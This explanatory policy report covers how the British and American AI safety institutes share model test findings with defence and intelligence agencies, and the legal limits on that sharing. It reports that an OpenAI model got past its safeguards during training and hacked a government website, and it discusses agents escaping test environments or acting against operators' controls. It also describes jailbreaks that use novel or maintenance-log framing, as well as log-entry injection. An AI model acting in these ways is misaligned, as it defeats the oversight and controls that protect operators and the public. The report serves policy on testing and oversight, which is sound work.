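# How national AI safety institutes share findings with defence agencies, and where the sharing stops

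## The institutes, the defence bodies and the findings they could share

An AI safety institute is a government body, usually civilian, that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Its staff test, for instance, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and whether people can get round the developer's protections. Britain and the United States run the two best-known institutes, and several other countries have founded their own. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have an interest in the findings because they buy the same models, run them on their own networks and expect adversaries to use them. But most of these agencies sit in other departments, under stricter secrecy rules, and they want the results for their own purposes.

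Institutes do much of their testing before a model is released. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives the institute's staff access to the model. They run each task many times and count the successes, separately attack the model's safeguards, and report back to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after launch and has more than 100 technical staff. It investigates questions including how far AI can assist a cyber attack and whether a system could copy itself or evade its operators' control.

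Reliable results are hard to get from such tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without human prompting), told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). No standard method exists yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so anyone who receives a finding second-hand also needs to know how the testers arrived at it.

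The institutes have little power of their own. Companies give them access voluntarily, and neither the British nor the American institute can order a developer to fix a model or withhold it. A finding does little good until it reaches someone who can act on it, and for a fair number of findings that is someone in defence.

### The American institute's names, mission and budget

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but promised that commercial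 AI would meet "our national security standards".

The third name followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not alter older contracts or regulations. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The older abbreviation still appears even on NIST's own pages and is handier for referring to the body at any date.

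NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may endanger national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and is supposed to coordinate its evaluations with the Defense Department (the Department of War in current executive documents) and the intelligence agencies.

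CAISI does all this on a very small budget. In November 2026 the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, and a columnist in Mint's *AI oversight* called it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The gap is about to widen, since the British government's budget of October 2026 added £120 million for the institute, as Professional Security reported in *Budget comments*. That is nearly two years' worth of the existing funding. CAISI has no permanent leader, and according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A centre of that size can hardly employ its own weapons chemists or build its own secure laboratories, so it has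 to borrow them.

### Who wants the results

On the defence side, the intelligence and cyber agencies are the most interested in the institutes' findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A model that finds software flaws quickly is relevant to both jobs. Executive Order 14409 set a 30-day deadline for prioritising the cyber defence of those networks, which suggests the White House thinks the problem is near (Federal Register, 2026). Britain's equivalent is GCHQ, with the National Cyber Security Centre as its public-facing arm. Institutes and agencies can also be linked through their staff, as with UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, who used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer.

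The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It is not a defence body, though it appears alongside the NSA in most American arrangements.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) helps the armed forces adopt AI, so its staff want to know what a model does well and where it fails. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, does some of this work. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* names the laboratory among UK AISI's partners.

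Procurement offices write the contracts. Before signing, a contracting officer has to judge whether a product is fit for its use, and after signing, whether a new version has introduced a new defect. The officer seldom has a team that can test a frontier model. The vendor does, but it has an interest in making the sale. An independent test result would be very useful to the officer if it arrived before the decision and covered the version on offer.

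### Five kinds of finding

A "finding" here means a test result that someone could act on. There are five kinds, and who can act on a finding depends heavily on which kind it is.

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do serious harm or help a person do it. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer could delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, and intelligence analysts could reassess which groups pose a threat.

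A model's safeguards, which are a separate matter, include its training to refuse certain requests and the filters that screen its answers. A safeguard is weak if a determined user can defeat it. For example, a model might refuse to write attack code when asked outright but write it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. Only the developer can fix that weakness, but a cyber agency could still use the finding to watch for attackers who have found the same trick.

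Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A robustness defect can cause harm without an ill-intentioned user, though an enemy may exploit it. For example, a model that identifies missile launchers in drone footage might label them as lorries when they are covered in snow. The programme office that fields the system can restrict its use the same day, but the supplier has to retrain the model, which takes longer. Civilian institutes probably have least to offer here, because they mostly test general-purpose models and rarely see drone footage.

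Some findings concern flaws that a model has discovered in other people's software. In October 2026 AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British government was among them. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, nobody had yet reported a successful attack using the flaws. An institute could find a similar vulnerability when it tests a model's cyber skills. The finding would be as useful to attackers as to defenders until the software's maintainers wrote a fix and everyone who runs the software, including the armed forces, installed it.

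The fifth kind is an incident in which a model does something harmful or unauthorised during training or testing. AFP recalled a case that came to light in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics. The developer can stop the run and preserve the records. The website's owner has to fix the vulnerability, and a cyber agency can check whether the model accessed anyone else's systems.

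CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the practices concern AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the operator's rules or controls, and they include confirming containment before agents resume work. That definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of "incident", since it seems to exclude an agent that does damage while following its instructions exactly. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when agents go rogue.

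A single test can produce several kinds of finding. If an agent escapes its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, the escape is an incident, the flaw is a vulnerability, and the agent's ability to find and use the flaw is evidence of a dangerous capability. The developer, the maintainer of the flawed software and the NSA each need some of this information, but perhaps none of them should have all of it.

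### Why each side needs the other, and where their aims part

The institutes have access and skill in measurement. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). UK AISI describes its own access to companies' development methods as "privileged". That access depends on trust. A company that shows a civilian tester how to defeat its safeguards expects the tester to help repair them, and it might well hesitate to show the same thing to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers. This reluctance may be limited, since several leading developers sell to the military and evidently don't mind the association, but giving an agency a list of a product's weaknesses is different from selling it the product.

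Defence agencies have intelligence, facilities and operational knowledge that the institutes mostly can't get elsewhere. In the nerve-agent example, testers can measure how far the model helps with a given step of the process, but people who read intelligence reports have to judge whether any hostile group is actually stuck at that step, which determines how alarming the result is. Defence agencies also have buildings and networks in which staff can handle such material lawfully, and they operate deployed systems. Only the operator knows what a model is connected to and what happens when it fails. The TRAINS Taskforce, the American interagency testing group that CAISI convenes, depends on this exchange. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, each member lends its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources to joint work.

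An institute tests AI systems to reduce risk to the public, whereas a defence ministry wants military advantage and mission assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will work when a mission depends on it. These purposes coincide almost entirely for robustness defects, because neither gains from a model that mistakes a launcher for a lorry. They can conflict over a software vulnerability. An institute would normally tell the maintainers at once, but an intelligence agency may see the vulnerability as a way into an adversary's network that a repair would close. They can also conflict over safeguards, because a military cyber team with lawful orders would regard a model's refusal as a fault, even if the same refusal protects the public from attackers.

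The roles of the institutes and the defence agencies overlap. The NSA's work includes defending networks, and CAISI's focus areas, in a presentation by NIST (2026), included tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, which are effectively defence concerns. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter in need of secrecy, and that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On that view, the danger is that findings will reach defence agencies easily but nobody else. It is just as reasonable to worry that findings from a centre with $10 million and no permanent head will never reach defence agencies at all, and each worry could be justified for different findings.

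### Three levels of information

Whether an institute can share a finding also depends on the level of secrecy assigned to it. Anyone can read public findings, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Fewer American findings are now public because CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Congress began asking why in August 2026.

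Reading unclassified but restricted information requires no security clearance, but a law, contract or handling rule limits who may see it. American agencies mark much of it "controlled unclassified information"; British officials use the marking "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE". This category includes a developer's trade secrets and, as a rule, would include the details of an unrepaired flaw or a working method for defeating a safeguard. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of products that companies have often not yet released, so a large share of its raw results presumably belongs in this category.

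Classified information is information that a government has formally judged would damage national security if disclosed. The United States grades it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To read it, a person needs a clearance of the right grade and a work-related need to know, and must use approved rooms and networks. The NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model, as Heise noted in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

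Each piece of information has its own level, and one finding can include pieces at all three. A model's poor score on a safeguard test may be public while the prompts that got past the safeguards are restricted, and a report that a particular foreign service has been using those prompts would be classified. Information also moves up the levels more easily than down. An institute can pass an unclassified result to a cleared analyst fairly easily, but once the analyst has combined it with intelligence, the product may be classified, and the tester who made the original measurement may have no right to read it.

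## Testing agreements and the interagency taskforce in the United States

CAISI obtains unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these were memoranda of understanding that would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda non-binding, so CAISI presumably has no legal remedy if a company stops supplying models.

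In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not name the earlier partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* treated the same three companies as the earlier partners. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated, which seems more likely because the 2024 agreements were with those two companies.

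### From the developer's model to the tester's report

A tester learns little about whether a model can plan a cyber attack if the model refuses to discuss the subject. Developers therefore often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To test the safeguards themselves, testers also need a version that still has them.

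Some developers supply much more than a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into access at various stages of development. That access included non-public configurations, internal security information and data on Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers used this material to look for ways around the protections. An attacker could do the same, so a developer has good reason to care who else in the government can see it.

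CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month if the count began with the 2024 agreements. The total is a poor measure of sharing because NIST did not break it down by company or subject or say how many evaluations involved defence staff, and fewer of CAISI's reports are now public.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. An NSA analyst who helps run a test sees every prompt and answer, but one who comments on a finished summary sees only what CAISI put in it. NIST has not said which kind of access is more common.

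The agreements also support testing in classified environments. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but nobody can check a model's advice on, say, a nuclear device without comparing it with facts that are themselves secret. If the developer lets the government run the model on a classified network, cleared specialists can make that comparison. The drawback is that the result may be secret too, and the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read a finding about their own product. (Executive Order 14409 created a separate classified process, in which participating developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners receive the model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).)

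CAISI then reports back to the developer, hoping for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". There is some evidence that the feedback works. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), both companies described concrete security improvements in September 2025 that they had made because of CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI. All the parties benefit if the arrangement looks useful, but in announcing the improvements the companies also admitted that there had been something to fix. eWeek pointed out that a review after launch can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

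### What the public can read

Neither CAISI nor any of the five companies appears to have published the text of an agreement, so outsiders know the terms only from announcements. Within a week of the May 2026 announcement, the Commerce Department had taken down its page about the three new agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. NIST's version of the announcement is still online.

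According to the announcements, CAISI may test models before and after release, other agencies may take part, and classified testing is possible. The announcements omit the terms that govern sharing: which agencies may receive a result and for what uses, how long the testers may keep the model, and whether the developer can object before a report goes to a new recipient. These terms may differ from one company's agreement to the next.

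### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. The Defense Department joined through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The other founding members were the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

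The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories to the taskforce, all named in its copy of the founding notice. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Much of the government's most sensitive weapons knowledge therefore enters the taskforce through a civilian department.

NIST gave the taskforce a wide range of subjects: nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". It did not define the last of these, which could mean testing whether a model would help a hostile state build a better guided missile, or how well the model could plan an American supply convoy. NIST's stated aim of preventing adversaries from misusing American technology suggests the first kind of test, but its aim of maintaining American leadership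 in AI could also cover the second.

The members work together to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), assess risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* describes each agency as contributing in its own field. For example, a biologist from the National Institutes of Health would judge a model's advice on a virus, and an NSA specialist its attack code.

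When the taskforce began, Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and intended to repeal the order under which President Biden had created the institute. Defense One reported doubt about the institute's future. TRAINS survived the institute's change of name and grew. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, compared with six bodies listed in the heading of the founding notice, although how much it grew depends on whether the NSA is counted separately from the Defense Department. NIST's updated notice does not name the new participants. The taskforce also lacks a secure legal footing, since CAISI itself had no permanent basis in statute as of May 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that month that draft legislation to provide one had not passed.

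NIST's public descriptions of the taskforce contain no charter or rules of procedure. They also omit who chooses the models for joint testing, whether members receive raw results or summaries, whether the developer learns which agencies took part, and what a representative may do with a result afterwards. This last gap matters most for defence. An Army office could buy a model unaware of a weakness that the CDAO's representative knows about, and no public rule requires or permits the representative to warn the office.

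### The law on passing a finding on

Federal law has no single rule on whether CAISI may pass a developer's information to the Defense Department, so officials have to satisfy several that Congress and the agencies wrote for other purposes.

The testing agreements themselves may limit what CAISI can share. Companies that show unreleased products to outsiders normally insist on confidentiality terms, which define the protected information and limit who may receive it. CAISI's agreements presumably include such terms or come with a separate non-disclosure agreement. Results can still be passed on with the developer's knowledge. Alder reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and passed the results to its American counterpart under an agreement between the two bodies, and that Anthropic mentioned this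 in its launch post. A developer might feel differently about a transfer to the NSA than about one between safety institutes.

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, also makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or details of its processes and operations "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and the employee loses their job. The Act has no express exception for disclosure to a colleague in another agency. A lawyer could argue that a transfer within the government is not a disclosure under the Act, but few testers would want to risk prosecution on that argument.

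The agencies also cannot easily authorise the disclosure themselves. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a regulation can authorise disclosure if an agency issued it properly and on the basis of a statute. An ordinary memorandum between two agencies hardly meets that standard. A CAISI employee who is careless with a developer's secrets therefore risks prison, although the developer can apparently withdraw from its own memorandum without penalty.

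Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, but the agency may withhold records covered by an exemption. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's description of its classifiers should meet that test easily.

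CAISI's own measurements are less protected from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from a person, and the government produced these measurements itself. According to the Justice Department's guide to the Act, government-generated information falls outside the exemption unless it would reveal what the company supplied. Other exemptions may apply, such as the one for internal deliberations. The Act does not stop one agency from giving a record to another, but each transfer creates another copy at an agency that must then answer requests for it, and a cautious developer may object to sharing for that reason alone.

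A cooperative research and development agreement would close most of this gap. Under section 3710a of title 15, a federal laboratory may provide staff, facilities and equipment, but not money, to a joint project with a company. Officials may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that the company contributes. The laboratory may also withhold project results for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests, if the results would have been confidential had the company supplied them. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones simply "agreements", so it is unclear whether any developer has this protection.

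Federal agencies also make agreements with one another, often under the Economy Act (31 U.S.C. § 1535) when one agency pays another for work. The ordering agency must have the funds, and its head must decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that no commercial firm could do the work as conveniently or cheaply. CAISI could use the Act to pay a national laboratory to run a test.

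Agencies can also cooperate without payment. In autumn 2024, the Commerce Department announced that it had signed a memorandum with the Energy Department to support joint research and information sharing. The two departments planned to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, and technologies for protecting proprietary commercial data. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has since worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping the data confidential. An agreement between agencies can settle who does the work and how they store the results, but it can't waive the rights of a developer that didn't sign it.

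The handling rule for controlled unclassified information, part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows more sharing than the other rules. An agency should give another agency access if the access serves a lawful government purpose and no law or authorised dissemination limit prohibits it. "Lawful government purpose" includes nearly anything within an agency's legal authority, which can mean buying software or breaking into a foreign network. In practice, any narrower limit on use has to come from the developer's agreement. Section 3510 of title 44 extends the penalties for unlawful disclosure to the staff of an agency that receives information from another, which protects the developer against leaks but not against uses it objects to.

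### A hypothetical case: the maintenance log

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model under a confidential agreement. The model refuses to write malicious code, but a tester finds that it complies in 14 of 20 attempts when the request looks like an entry in a vehicle maintenance log. An Army programme office plans to buy an assistant that uses this model to read maintenance logs. The office needs to know about the finding because an enemy who inserted a false entry could perhaps turn the assistant against the Army's own network.

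CAISI's staff first check the agreement. If it lets them share results with TRAINS members to assess national security risks, the CDAO's representative may read the report. The representative has no right to forward a copy to the Army office, which is not a member.

The staff next decide what they can send. A general warning that the assistant should not trust instructions in log entries reveals almost nothing about the developer, and CAISI could probably send it the same day. The working prompts and the name of the unreleased model would be harder to share.

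To send those, CAISI asks the developer for written consent that names the office, the documents and the permitted use. This permission matters most because it satisfies the confidentiality terms, and it should also remove the legal risk under the Trade Secrets Act and lift any ban on disclosure in a cooperative research agreement. The developer agrees that the Army may use the report to configure the assistant safely but not to compare suppliers.

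CAISI then marks the report as controlled unclassified information and confirms that the office has a lawful government purpose. It also has to consider contractors, because programme offices rely heavily on outside firms for technical advice, and one of those firms might also work for a rival developer. Marking the report "FED ONLY" would restrict it to federal employees, but that might exclude contractors who are the only people in the office able to understand it.

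Finally, the Army office accepts the conditions. It promises to store the report securely, not to forward it, and to consult CAISI if a journalist requests the report. Under Executive Order 12600 of 1987, agencies generally have to notify a company before they release its confidential commercial information, so the developer would have a chance to object. If the test had taken place on a classified network, an official with authority over classification would also have to approve an unclassified version, or the office would need cleared readers and a suitable room.

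If the developer refuses, the office gets only the general warning. CAISI could repeat the test through an ordinary account once the model is on sale, and would then owe the developer much less secrecy, but the Army may have signed the contract by then. The developer could also tell the Army everything on the day it receives CAISI's feedback, and would need no one's permission because the information is its own. That would be by far the quickest way, but the company would have to volunteer a defect to a customer during a sale.

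### Sharing for one purpose and not another

The developer in this case allowed one use and ruled out another. Such a limit makes sense only if the parties agree on what the testing is for, and their public statements vary. Fox Business reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described the company's agreement as a way to test its models, assess safeguards and help mitigate national security and large-scale public safety risks. The UK AI Security Institute says its work with developers has two purposes, to help governments understand AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their security. Neither statement mentions purchasing. NIST also expects the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition, which an official could cite to justify many uses.

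CAISI helps federal buyers under a separate memorandum with the General Services Administration, which purchases for civilian agencies. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), CAISI contributes measurement frameworks, guidelines for pre-deployment assessments and tools for checking systems after deployment. Buyers can apply these methods to any product without seeing a developer's secrets. Keeping this work separate from the testing of developers' models is good, though it depends on discipline if the same few employees do both.

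Using confidential results in purchasing decisions would penalise developers for cooperating. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model and its internal security data will have more known weaknesses than a rival that gives CAISI nothing. If a contracting officer sees those weaknesses, the rival will look safer, and the cooperative developer will supply less next time. The problem may be limited because, according to Tom's Hardware, every major American frontier developer participates, but it would still arise with smaller firms that compete for defence contracts and with new entrants.

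There is also a strong argument for sharing the findings. It is hard to justify one part of the government buying a product in ignorance of a dangerous defect that another part knows about. Most people would probably say that a soldier's safety outweighs a supplier's embarrassment. One compromise is to let the programme office use the findings to fix the defect but not to choose between bidders. That limit is hard to keep, because an officer who has read the report for safety reasons will remember it when the bids arrive.

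Offensive use is a more serious problem. A model without safeguards can itself be an attack tool, and a reliable method of defeating safeguards lets an operator turn other people's copies of the model into one. The NSA, which conducts espionage as well as defence, has been a member of TRAINS since it began. A developer may be willing to let NSA specialists measure how well its model finds software flaws but object if their colleagues use the test copy to find flaws to exploit. Public information doesn't show that this has happened, or which clause would prevent it.

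Anthropic's position in 2026 shows that the concern is practical. The company had a testing agreement with CAISI and had given government testers non-public configurations of its systems. In March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and Tom's Hardware reported in May that two lawsuits were unresolved. Anthropic was therefore in court over its safeguards while parts of the Defense Department sat on the taskforce through which other agencies join CAISI's tests. The company would have wanted to know what those members could share with their department.

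A developer has little means of checking how its reports are used, since it can't inspect the NSA's files and may never learn that someone used a report for a purpose the developer had ruled out. Its main sanction is to stop cooperating, which works only if it finds out. Informal channels make checking harder because a conversation leaves no copy to trace, even when a written agreement lists the agencies that may receive a finding. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

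## Classified testing led by the National Security Agency

Since June 2026, the US government has had a second, classified route to unreleased models, alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. The NSA's director makes the main decision under this scheme. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June. The order deals mostly with defending government networks, and the testing scheme is in section 3.

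### Section 3, clause by clause

Three officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the scheme: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (the White House official for cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, whose role comes through that last consultation.

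Clause (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark would probably consist of hacking tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and the threshold would probably be a score on those tasks. Outsiders don't know the tasks or the score. The officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides what a developer learns about its own model.

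The NSA director then makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials, but the list does not include Commerce or NIST. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean judging models, while the Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both. On either reading, CAISI must be consulted on the design of the test but not on which models meet it. That is odd, since CAISI may already have tested the model. The director is free to ask CAISI's opinion, and the NSA sits on the taskforce that CAISI chairs, but the order does not require anyone to ask.

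Under the voluntary framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The access is subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The word "use" would allow a condition that the NSA may test a model but not spy with it. Nobody outside the scheme knows whether the framework contains such a condition.

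The 30 days end when the partners get the model, normally some time before the public does. Such staged release predates the order. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic had shared a preview of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, with 150 participants in cyber defence so that they could repair the flaws first. The order defines the partnerships' purpose as secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for membership. A security firm on the list gets a powerful product before its competitors, so the officials who help choose the partners gain some commercial influence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, the institute's parent agency, publish criteria based on what a partner does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would also give NIST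 a definite role in the scheme.

Clause (c) bars any reading of section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The concession is smaller than it looks because, as Just Security pointed out, the administration would have needed some basis in statute to impose such a requirement lawfully. The clause also does not affect agencies' powers under other laws.

Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, on 12 June. After a demonstration that users could defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, its publicly available version with reduced capabilities. According to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which draws partly on a reportedly leaked letter, the controls barred access for all foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic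 withdrew both models from all users. Commerce restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable four days later. The finding about weak safeguards had therefore reached an official who could act on it, in the department that houses CAISI rather than in the NSA.

Critics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* put it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the withdrawal of Fable and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to only a few American companies, apparently at the government's request. Reddy went further in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writing that the government had used the voluntary system itself to shape the terms of two releases. The dates don't support that, since officials did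 not finish the framework until August, and the controls on Anthropic rested on a separate power. A weaker but more convincing claim is that a company will hesitate to decline the NSA's invitation after watching Commerce take a rival's product off the market.

### Findings that the cyber benchmark misses

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold, so the NSA director would have no ground for designating it and the 30-day access would never begin. Defence officials would then depend on CAISI's own agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce to learn of the danger. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, wanted designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and of a model's ability to speed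 up AI research. The America First Policy Institute would add benchmarks for fields such as biological weapons once those capabilities are advanced enough. That seems late, since nobody can know that a model has reached that level until someone has built the test.

If a model qualifies because of its hacking skill, government testers could also ask it chemistry questions. The access clause does not limit them to cyber tests, though a developer's conditions on use might. They would still need specialists from elsewhere, such as the Energy Department's laboratories, but the order requires coordination with other agencies only "as appropriate".

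Robustness defects fit the framework even less well. A cyber benchmark would show that a model is very good at attacks, but not that it misreads a maintenance log an enemy has altered. New versions are a further problem for defence buyers. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework applied only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental versions. But a routine update can easily change how an assistant behaves in a vehicle depot, and the Army would want to know about that too.

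Some biological testing may come from the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Also by the end of the year, they are to announce a timetable for internal controls in areas including cyber and biological security, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Company staff and company-paid auditors would produce the findings, and none of the milestones in these reports requires the companies or auditors to share them with CAISI or the NSA.

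The scheme may also miss models that a company keeps for its own staff. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, which internal models don't have. The America First Policy Institute estimated that these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Clause (b) lets developers ask about models under development, but it is unclear whether or when the government would then get access. The institute proposes, among other things, that each company report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices on its best internal capabilities. This would be a modest burden, and it would give the NSA and the civilian testers the same information.

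### A hypothetical case: ten days before release

If a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on Monday 1 March 2027 and offers the government the full 30 days, access opens on Saturday 30 January. Sacks wrote that government lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days. Excluding weekends and Presidents' Day, the testers have 19 working days, and they will spend some of those installing the model on a secure network.

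On Friday 19 February, 20 days in, they establish that the model can, without help, break into a controller that many water plants use to open and close valves. Ten days remain, five of them working days.

The NSA first has to decide what to tell the developer. The result is probably classified. If the developer has engineers with the right clearance, they can read it that afternoon. Otherwise an official must approve an unclassified version, which could easily take half the following week. The developer might then train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter, shorten the list of partners or postpone the release. It might also reasonably go ahead with the release, because several of the partners are water utilities that need the model to find and repair the same weakness.

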